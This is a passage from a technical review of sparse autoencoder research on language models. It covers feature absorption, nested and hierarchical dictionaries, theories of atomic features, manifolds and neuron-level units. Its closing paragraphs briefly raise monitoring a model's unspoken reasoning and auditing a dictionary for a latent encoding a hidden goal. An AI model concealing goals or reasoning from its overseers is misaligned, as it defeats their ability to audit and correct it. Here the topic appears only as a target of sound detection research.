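3. **Reconstruct.** Rebuild the activation from the active latents among the first 2,048, then from those among the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
4. **Train.** Add up the errors of all five reconstructions and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is:

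$$\sum_{m \in M}\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

Here *M* is the set of cut-off points. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one after position 30,720 contributes only to the last. Because some reconstructions use only the early latents, training favours early latents that help on many inputs.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the bird latent is among the first 2,048 and the penguin latent comes after position 30,720. The activation for a penguin is the sum of a bird direction and a penguin direction, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. If the penguin latent has absorbed the bird direction and the bird latent does not fire, the full dictionary still has no error, but the four smaller dictionaries reconstruct nothing and each has a squared error of 2. If the bird latent fires, each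 of the four has a squared error of only 1. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss for every penguin, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing.

Bussmann and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". A dictionary of 1,000 had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent no longer fired on those names. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and also a general latent that still fired on both.

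On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents, using the first-letter test for absorption. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, and explained variance fell by two percentage points. Some drop in explained variance is unsurprising, because only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and a bird latent that stays active uses one of those places. When more latents were active, the language model predicted about equally well from the two reconstructions.

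When Bussmann and colleagues weakened the nested objective, either by giving less weight to the errors of the smaller dictionaries or by using three nested sizes instead of five, absorption increased and the results moved towards those of an ordinary SAE. This strengthens the case that the objective is responsible for the difference.

However, narrow latents such as those for "Lily" and "Sue" remained after the change. The experiment helps explain why broad latents disappear or develop gaps, but it does not show whether the narrow latents match features of the model.

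Matryoshka training also reduced composition, though by less. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of a BatchTopK dictionary and a Matryoshka dictionary, each with 36,864 latents. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. Many Matryoshka latents therefore still share components.

It is less clear whether nesting makes individual latents easier to understand. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found them less interpretable than latents from a TopK SAE, although reconstruction was about equally good. They measured the correlation between a latent's firing and a language model's predictions of it from a description. The correlation was 0.74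 for latents in the innermost dictionary, but the average fell to 0.57 when they included the outer ones. Peter and Søgaard trained on a tenth as much text as Bussmann and colleagues and used an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, either of which could explain the disagreement.

As dictionary size grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost every measure, while other types often got worse. That is encouraging for larger dictionaries, but the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about a million latents, 16 times as many as the 65,536-latent dictionaries, so extending the result to that size would still be a large extrapolation.

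### Penalizing similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, left the dictionary unordered and added a penalty on latents with similar directions. C2R stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. For each latent *i*, the method finds the latent *j* with the closest decoder direction and adds this to the loss:

$$\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\,\big(\|\mathbf{f}_i\| + \|\mathbf{f}_j\|\big)$$

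Here ‖**f**ᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent *i*'s squared firing strengths over a batch of inputs. Unlike the L1 penalty, this norm depends on how firing is distributed across the batch as well as on its total.

Take a batch of 300 birds, of which 100 are penguins, with every feature at strength 1:

| Quantity | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total firing (L1) | 400 | 341 |
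| ‖**f**ᵢ‖ + ‖**f**ⱼ‖ | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| cos² of the two directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| C2R penalty for the pair | 0 | 14.1 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the C2R penalty. Most of the C2R difference in this example comes from the cosine, and very little from the batch totals. Jin and colleagues' proof that C2R discourages absorption covers only the batch totals, and it applies only when absorption already exceeds a certain level, which is 41% in the example. On real data, 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked met this condition.

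C2R was tested on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, and the results were averaged over five random seeds. Absorption was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.066 for C2R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. Compared with BatchTopK, reconstruction was slightly better with C2R and slightly worse with Matryoshka. OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes similar directions without using batch totals, had an absorption of 0.082. Its margin of error overlaps with C2R's, so the batch totals may add little.

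Jin and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 cut absorption from 0.19 to 0.06 with no loss of reconstruction quality, which is good evidence that much of the absorption in an ordinary dictionary is unnecessary. Raising it to 10 cut absorption further, to 0.04, but reconstruction began to worsen.

The evidence on splitting is weaker. The ordinary dictionaries in this comparison needed only 1.10 latents per letter, compared with 1.04 for C2R, and the margins of error overlap. Absorption also varies by model. For Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, the BatchTopK dictionary already had an absorption rate of only 0.007.

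C2R also reduced the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.10. Researchers often use this similarity as a measure of composition, but C2R's training penalizes it directly. If the model stores related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the penalty could push latents away from the correct directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

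### Parents as part of the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE has broad and narrow latents but does not record which belong together. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) assigned latents to parents during training. The latents form layers, and a child can fire only if its parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer, together with the layers above it, must reconstruct the activation. Every few thousand steps, the method moves dead latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

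Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. The Tree SAEs had similar absorption and splitting to Matryoshka SAEs, and better reconstruction than either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. But the rigid structure left more latents dead.

Shen and colleagues let a latent have no parent, one or several. To build their adaptive graph SAE, they start with a trained dictionary and choose a set of parents for each latent. They then train the dictionary to fit those choices, correct absorption and add latents where errors persist. They repeat this cycle, choosing all the parents again each time.

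The correction reverses Chanin and colleagues' derivation of absorption. It removes the parent's direction from the child's decoder direction and makes the parent fire more strongly to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Shen and colleagues applied one such correction to a trained SAE. Absorption fell from 42% to 28%, while explained variance changed by 0.00004 and L0 by 0.03. This test isolates the correction's effect particularly well because everything else about the dictionary stayed the same.

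They also compared complete training methods on Gemma 2 2B, where the adaptive graph SAE had 30,720 latents. A language model judged whether a sample of the parent–child relations made sense:

| Method | L0 | Absorption | Sensible single-parent relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK | 50 | 51% | 69% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 13% | 30% |
| Tree SAE | 41 | 5% | 23% |
| Adaptive graph | 50 | 9% | 77% |

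Low absorption evidently does not guarantee a sensible hierarchy. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest sensible relations. The ordinary dictionary had the most absorption, yet it had almost as many sensible relations as the adaptive graph.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers looked for parents. They searched the ordinary dictionary with a version of their own method, but for the Matryoshka SAE they used a scaled version of masked cosine similarity, the measure Bricken and colleagues used for their graph. Cao and colleagues had compared four versions of that measure and found that the scaled one was the worst at identifying parents. The Matryoshka SAE could therefore contain better relations than the table shows.

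### Training on the model's output

All of these methods train the SAE to reconstruct activations, including any details that the language model never uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and penalized differences between the resulting next-word probabilities and the original ones, while keeping the L1 penalty.

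A reconstruction could give the right output by making the later layers work differently from normal. To discourage this, the researchers trained another version that also had to match the original activations in those later layers. They compared three dictionaries, each with 46,080 latents at the start of training, that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE must match | L0 | Alive latents | Increase in prediction loss |
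|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The decoder directions were also closer to orthogonal to each other. Compared with the ordinary dictionary, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower for the dictionary trained on output alone and 0.04 lower for the one that also matched later layers. Having fewer alive latents did not explain the difference.

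These results suggest that some latents in an ordinary dictionary describe distinctions with little effect on the model's predictions. The dictionary trained to match the model's output and later layers preserved the predictions slightly better than the ordinary one, with 11,000 fewer alive latents. Braun and colleagues did not identify which latents it lacked, so some may have represented separate, unimportant features rather than splits of a broader one. A distinction that matters only on rare inputs would also have little effect on the average loss.

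The larger drop in cosine similarity, from dictionaries trained on output alone, is hard to interpret. These dictionaries differed greatly between random seeds, and their reconstructions led to quite different activations in later layers, so they may not describe the model's usual computation. Dictionaries trained to match later layers as well were much more consistent, but their drop was only a quarter as large. If similar directions are a fair sign of splitting, the more reliable version reduced splitting only modestly.

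### Hierarchies that come from the loss

A loss that rewards hierarchy tends to produce a hierarchy in the dictionary, whether or not the language model has one. The breadth of the early latents in a Matryoshka SAE is not evidence about the language model, because those latents are trained to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Nor is the fact that a child latent in a Tree SAE never fires without its parent, because the architecture guarantees this.

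Such a structure can be misleading because it can link latents with unrelated meanings. One Tree SAE latent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and two of its children fire on narrower sets of time words. Another child fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fires weakly on these political words, so the pair meets the rule for parent and child.

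Requiring the wrong structure can also make a dictionary less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 19 and a Tree SAE recovered 10. The adaptive graph SAE recovered all 24 along with their parents, but its assumptions closely matched how the researchers generated the data.

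Board-game models provide another check, because the board state supplies a list of properties that a good dictionary should represent. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs matched these properties about as well as other SAEs when few latents were active, and slightly worse when many were. One might have expected an improvement if nesting generally brought latents closer to a model's own features.

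The first-letter test is more favourable because its labels come from spelling, not from the SAE. The model can also spell the words on which an ordinary "starts with S" latent fails to fire, so a latent without those gaps more closely matches the model's spelling ability. Shen and colleagues also used single latents to change the model's answers. Compared with the best latents from an ordinary SAE, theirs had a 14% larger effect when switched on and a 21% larger effect when switched off, and both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters.

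This supports the broad latents for letters, but not the rest of the hierarchy. To find out how much structure the loss creates by itself, researchers could train the same SAEs on artificial features with no hierarchy, or on a language model with shuffled weights, as Bricken and colleagues did for single-token latents. If either test produced equally clear trees, the trees found in real models would be poor evidence of how those models organize concepts.

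## Whether a true number of features exists

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features. If so, that set must have a size. It is uncertain whether a model has a definite number of features, whether an SAE could recover them, and whether people who use dictionaries need to know the number. These questions can have different answers, since a model could have exactly ten million features that no SAE ever finds, and a dictionary with the wrong number of latents could still be useful.

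### Atoms and the uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the fullest case for a finite list. They postulate that a model builds its vector for every input *x* from *M* fixed directions, which they call atoms:

$$\mathbf{f}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The strengths *z*ᵢ are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero on any input. If the postulate is true, *M* is the number of features.

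The atoms must also differ enough that two different short descriptions never give almost the same vector. More exactly, for any list of weights **v** with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, the weighted sum of the atoms must be at least γ times as long as **v**, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The cosine between any two atoms can therefore be at most 1 − γ², or 0.75 if γ is 0.5. There can still be very many atoms, because the number of dimensions they need grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

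The uniqueness theorem also assumes that every group of *K* atoms occurs together in the inputs, in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. The atoms are then the only dictionary of *M* latents that meets the geometric condition and reconstructs every input exactly with at most *K* latents active. No dictionary of any size can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer than *K* active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than *M* latents needs at least 2*K* active latents on some inputs.

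Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8), so that *M* is 3 and *K* is 1. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) has one fewer latent and can still reconstruct every input, but it needs both latents for inputs in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which doubles the length of the longest description.

The assumption about proportions rules out composition. If "blue" and "square" vary independently in strength, their mixtures fill part of a plane. A "blue square" latent covers only one line in that plane, so no finite number of such latents can represent every mixture exactly. If the two features always had the same strength, one combined latent would represent them exactly and the theorem would not apply.

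Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems, used AI to prove the final ones, and verified the results with the proof checker Lean. The doubt is therefore about the assumptions, which are demanding. With 4,096 atoms and eight active at a time, about 2 × 10²⁴ different groups of atoms would have to occur. These would include groups that contain "penguin" but not "bird", so hierarchical features need a separate theorem.

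### The most common atoms come first

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has atoms, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this case. It assumes that the dictionary allows the correct number of active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that no atom always accompanies another. If *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common, a dictionary of size *m* has a latent for every atom that satisfies:

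$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of all atoms after the *m*th, and *C* is a constant independent of dictionary size. As *m* grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms pass the test. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly the atoms' frequencies fall. If the *i*th atom has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. Under Zipf's law, where frequency is proportional to 1/*i*, the guarantee nearly disappears unless the dictionary is already about as large as the full list of atoms. Michaud and colleagues found that the firing rates of latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries fell even more slowly, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57 instead of 1. Latents are not atoms, so the atoms'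 frequencies might fall faster, but if they don't, the theorem guarantees very little about real dictionaries.

SAEs did better in simulations than the guarantee requires. Peng and colleagues created 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active on each input, and trained SAEs of several sizes. In one setting with steeply falling frequencies, 94% to 96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary matched a latent in every larger one, judged by when the two fired. Because the simulated data satisfied the postulate by design, the results show that SAEs can find atoms where they exist but don't test whether language models have any.

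### Matches across sizes and training data

To test the theory on real models, Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. The researchers used about 90 million texts and nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072.

They called a latent *persistent* if every larger dictionary had a match for it with a cosine of at least 0.7. For Gemini, they also trained dictionaries of the same size from a different random seed, which gives an idea of how much agreement is possible:

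| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Match in another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary therefore survived through five doublings. This is consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries for GPT-2 keep adding novel latents, because the survivors would fill only about 2% of the largest dictionary. It is evidence against the idea that a growing dictionary keeps replacing all its broad latents with narrower ones.

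The percentage depends on the definition of a match. A direction halfway between "pet" and "cat" has a cosine of 0.71 with "pet", so a latent could pass the test even if its match fired only on cats. When Peng and colleagues instead required a correlation of 0.7 between firing strengths, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at 4,096 persisted.

The theory also predicts that common latents persist more often than rare ones, and they did. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. But common latents also receive more training examples, so the same pattern would appear if the rare latents had not settled by the end of training.

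In another test, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced far fewer matches, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain why the dictionaries agreed.

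These results are encouraging for the theory, but they are a weak test of it. The theory predicts that there will be matches but not how many, because the value of *C* and the frequencies of the atoms are unknown. It would also have been consistent with 30% of latents persisting instead of 70%. Comparing the results with embeddings from a model with shuffled weights would make the test stricter, because any matches there could not come from learned features.

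### Parents that disappear and return

According to the theorem for hierarchies, a sufficiently large dictionary should have latents that fire on the parent and on each of its children. Peng and colleagues tested this on the opening letters of words, places grouped by country and continent, and the classification of living things. For each category, they chose the best latent on one set of examples and measured its F1 score on another, which limits the advantage that large dictionaries get from lucky matches. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

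Some parents disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones, which the researchers call *mesoscale* feature splitting. The table gives the share of words with each opening on which the broadest latent for words starting with "a" fired:

| Dictionary size | Active latents | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
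| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the missing words. Peng and colleagues call this splitting, but it has the same form as the absorption in the "starts with S" latent.

They explain the sequence with *molecules*, latents whose directions combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, cats and dogs, and every input contains "pet" together with either "cat" or "dog". If a dictionary has only one latent for this family, the best choice is a mixture of all three atoms, which fires on every pet. With two latents, the best are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so the general pet latent returns.

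A third latent reduces the error only if the atoms' strengths vary. If every atom has strength 1, the two molecules already reconstruct every input exactly. If "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has strength 0.4, the "pet plus cat" molecule leaves a squared error of 0.18, while separate latents leave none. The hierarchical theorem assumes that parents and children occur in a wide range of proportions, which makes separate latents worthwhile.

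A limit on active latents can produce the same molecules even when the dictionary has plenty of room, because a molecule uses one active latent instead of two. In the experiment, the researchers had allowed 32 active latents in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

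The general latent therefore seems to have returned because more latents could be active, not because the dictionary was larger. The result supports the claim that broad and narrow latents can coexist in large dictionaries. But the theory's most surprising prediction was that lost parent latents would return as dictionaries grew, and no experiment has yet shown that a larger dictionary alone causes this.

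The same complication affects Peng and colleagues' account of the Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that the latents there are molecules that share an atom for the area, and that the sparsity penalty was too high for the atoms to separate. If so, related latents should become less similar with a larger budget. The median cosine among the latents for openings such as "ab" and "ap" did fall, from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, but the number of active latents also doubled between those sizes.

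### Deciding which latents are atoms

To find out what the molecules contain, Peng and colleagues treated the latents in the 131,072-latent dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Combining 17 latents from the larger dictionary reproduced about 95% of its squared length. The best 17 of 131,072 random directions would reproduce only about a tenth.

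Leask and colleagues had done nearly the opposite with their meta-SAE. Researchers can therefore describe broad latents as sums of narrow ones and, less completely, narrow latents as sums of broad ones, so a successful decomposition does not establish which set is more fundamental. Under the atomic theory, the more fundamental dictionary is the one that gives exact descriptions with the fewest active latents, but no real SAE gives exact descriptions.

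The choice of models also limits what the tests can show about Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. An embedding model summarizes a text and doesn't predict the next word, so a special feature for "the" in physics would be less useful to it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Their largest dictionary is also only an eighth the size of the smallest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Continuous features

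The main argument against a definite number comes from feature manifolds, which the atomic theory's geometric condition largely rules out. If *K* is at least 2, any three atoms must be linearly independent, so no plane can contain more than two. A dictionary with 24 directions around a circle in a plane violates this condition. The uniqueness theorem does not cover such a dictionary, so it does not show that the dictionary is worse than a set of atoms.

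Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with up to dozens of latents on exactly this shape, a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly, as each one came to cover a shorter arc. The reason is the same as for the blue square, where one direct step is shorter than two steps at right angles. If an SAE reconstructed every point exactly from the two nearest directions, the average total firing would be:

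| Latents, evenly spaced | Average total firing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

The gain never reaches zero but soon becomes tiny. A circle could therefore take up dozens of latents without preventing a million-latent dictionary from finding other features.

Manifolds with more dimensions are a greater threat. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Michaud and colleagues worked out what happens if every feature behaves in this way. Let the frequency of the *i*th feature be proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and let the loss on a feature with *n* latents be proportional to *n* to the power −β. When β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE of size *N* discovers grows as:

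$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. Estimates of α are much more speculative. Scaling laws for language models suggest values from 0.07 to 0.34, if features behave like the units of ability that some theories of scaling assume. A dictionary ten times as large would discover about six times as many features at the higher value and nearly ten times as many at the lower value, where manifolds would hardly matter.

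Tiling stopped early when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong. For points between 0.5 and 2 units from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because of the encoder. To stay inactive on a strong input at distance 2, 60 degrees from its direction, a latent needs a threshold of at least 1. It would then also be inactive on a weak input at distance 0.5 in exactly its own direction. Michaud and colleagues consider this early plateau the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm to SAEs in practice.

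They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Latents packed along a low-dimensional manifold should have neighbours with cosines close to 1, but few latents did. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, between 10 and 100 had a neighbour above 0.97, and those neighbours were dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. The SAE may have begun to tile something before one latent of each pair died. This is some evidence against widespread tiling, although a manifold with many dimensions could hold thousands of latents without any two being that close.

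### A manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found that the model represents this count on a curve in a low-dimensional part of its activation space. A family of sparse latents divides the curve into ranges, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of its surroundings.

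Here, we cannot infer the number of features from the number of latents. An SAE with twice as many latents for the character count could divide the line into ranges half as wide and still describe the same curve. One could reasonably say that the model has a single feature for line position, or that it has one for every character count it can distinguish.

Only some ordered quantities have this structure. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. It found curves with a similar family of latents when the model could calculate the quantity locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information from different positions or work out meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

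Peng and colleagues answer that atoms can also produce curves. They gave the Gemini model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and recorded the strengths of 12 latents related to months. Plotting these strengths, without using the latents' directions, reproduced the curve in the original embeddings. The strengths of eight colour latents likewise reproduced a curve for 374 colours. The curves came from latents that rise and fall together, so a curved representation does not prove that a finite list of features is impossible.

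Months are a favourable example for the claim that a definite number of features exists, because the calendar already divides the year into 12 named parts. Character counts have no natural divisions. The researchers also chose the date and colour latents by inspection. A set of 24 latents, each for half a month, might reproduce the curve just as well. The evidence would support a definite number only if the same division reappeared across dictionary sizes and seeds for a quantity that language does not already divide.

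Manifolds could also change what researchers count without making counting impossible, since a model might have a definite number of manifolds, some with one dimension and others with several. A July 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued that most interpretability research could adapt to such features with little change, and that it matters much more that the model adds its features together. To count manifolds, researchers would need a method that recognizes each one as a single object, which an ordinary SAE does not do.

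### The coastline test

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number of features keeps increasing as dictionaries grow, just as the measured length of a coastline increases, perhaps without limit, as the ruler gets shorter. They trained a small network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to decide whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. Tasks this simple limit how many meaningful features the network could have.

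The researchers did not count latents directly. They calculated each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total firing and used the entropy of these shares to find the number of *effective features*:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four latents with equal shares of the firing give an *F* of 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6. If every latent split into two equally active halves, *F* would double, so the measure can detect splitting.

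They varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, *F* kept growing across the whole range, which they attribute to the SAE dividing single features into arbitrary parts. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The plateau shows that a larger dictionary does not always lead to a larger count, but the result depends on the penalty. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute number varies with the design of the SAE, and recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. They know that a penalty of 0.01 is too weak because they know roughly what the network has to represent. Nobody knows this for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a plateau at one penalty would not show that the penalty was right.

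*F* can also level off while an SAE keeps finding rare features, because these add little to the total firing. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, but *F* was 5,600. A plateau in *F* is therefore weaker evidence for a finite list of features than a plateau in the number of distinct latents would be.

### Counting neurons instead

Cammarata and two Anthropic researchers argued in late 2026 that individual neurons are understandable. If they are right, researchers can use neurons as a model's units without learning a dictionary. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents. The number of neurons in a model is exact, finite and the same for everyone who studies it.

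The model's designers also chose this number, so it reveals little about how many concepts the model has. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it involved no SAE or sparsity penalty on a dictionary. It suggests that larger networks themselves make finer distinctions, which supports Bricken and colleagues' view that some narrow latents are real. It does not suggest that models of all sizes share one number of features.

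Even within one model, someone has to decide what counts as one thing. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% more have two related jobs. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as the same. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This could count as one job because the effect on the output is the same, or as two because different facts are involved.

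The evidence that neurons are the right units is still in dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to predict almost as well as they do with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about 20-fold. Even if each neuron is readable, the complete explanation of a single token might still be very long.

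Others doubt that the essay changes much. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Counting neurons also doesn't give the number of features in the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, but later layers read the sum of many such contributions. If the model represents San Francisco by combining several neurons' outputs, a list of neurons does not show whether that combination is one feature. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 address that question, which would remain even if every neuron were easy to understand.

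### Uses that need a complete list

Many practical tasks, including detecting harmful text and steering models, do not require a complete list or count of a model's concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

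Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team's main long-term aim had been to break models down fully into understandable parts. Over the past year, the team has focused more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring reasoning that a model does not put into words. A true number of features would matter less to this work than reliable evidence about the few features involved in a particular incident.

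Completeness matters most to someone who wants to show that something is absent. An auditor who finds no latent for a hidden goal learns little if the dictionary covers only a small part of what the model represents. Knowing the true number of features would help estimate how much is missing, but a dictionary with exactly that many latents could still lack the one the auditor needs.
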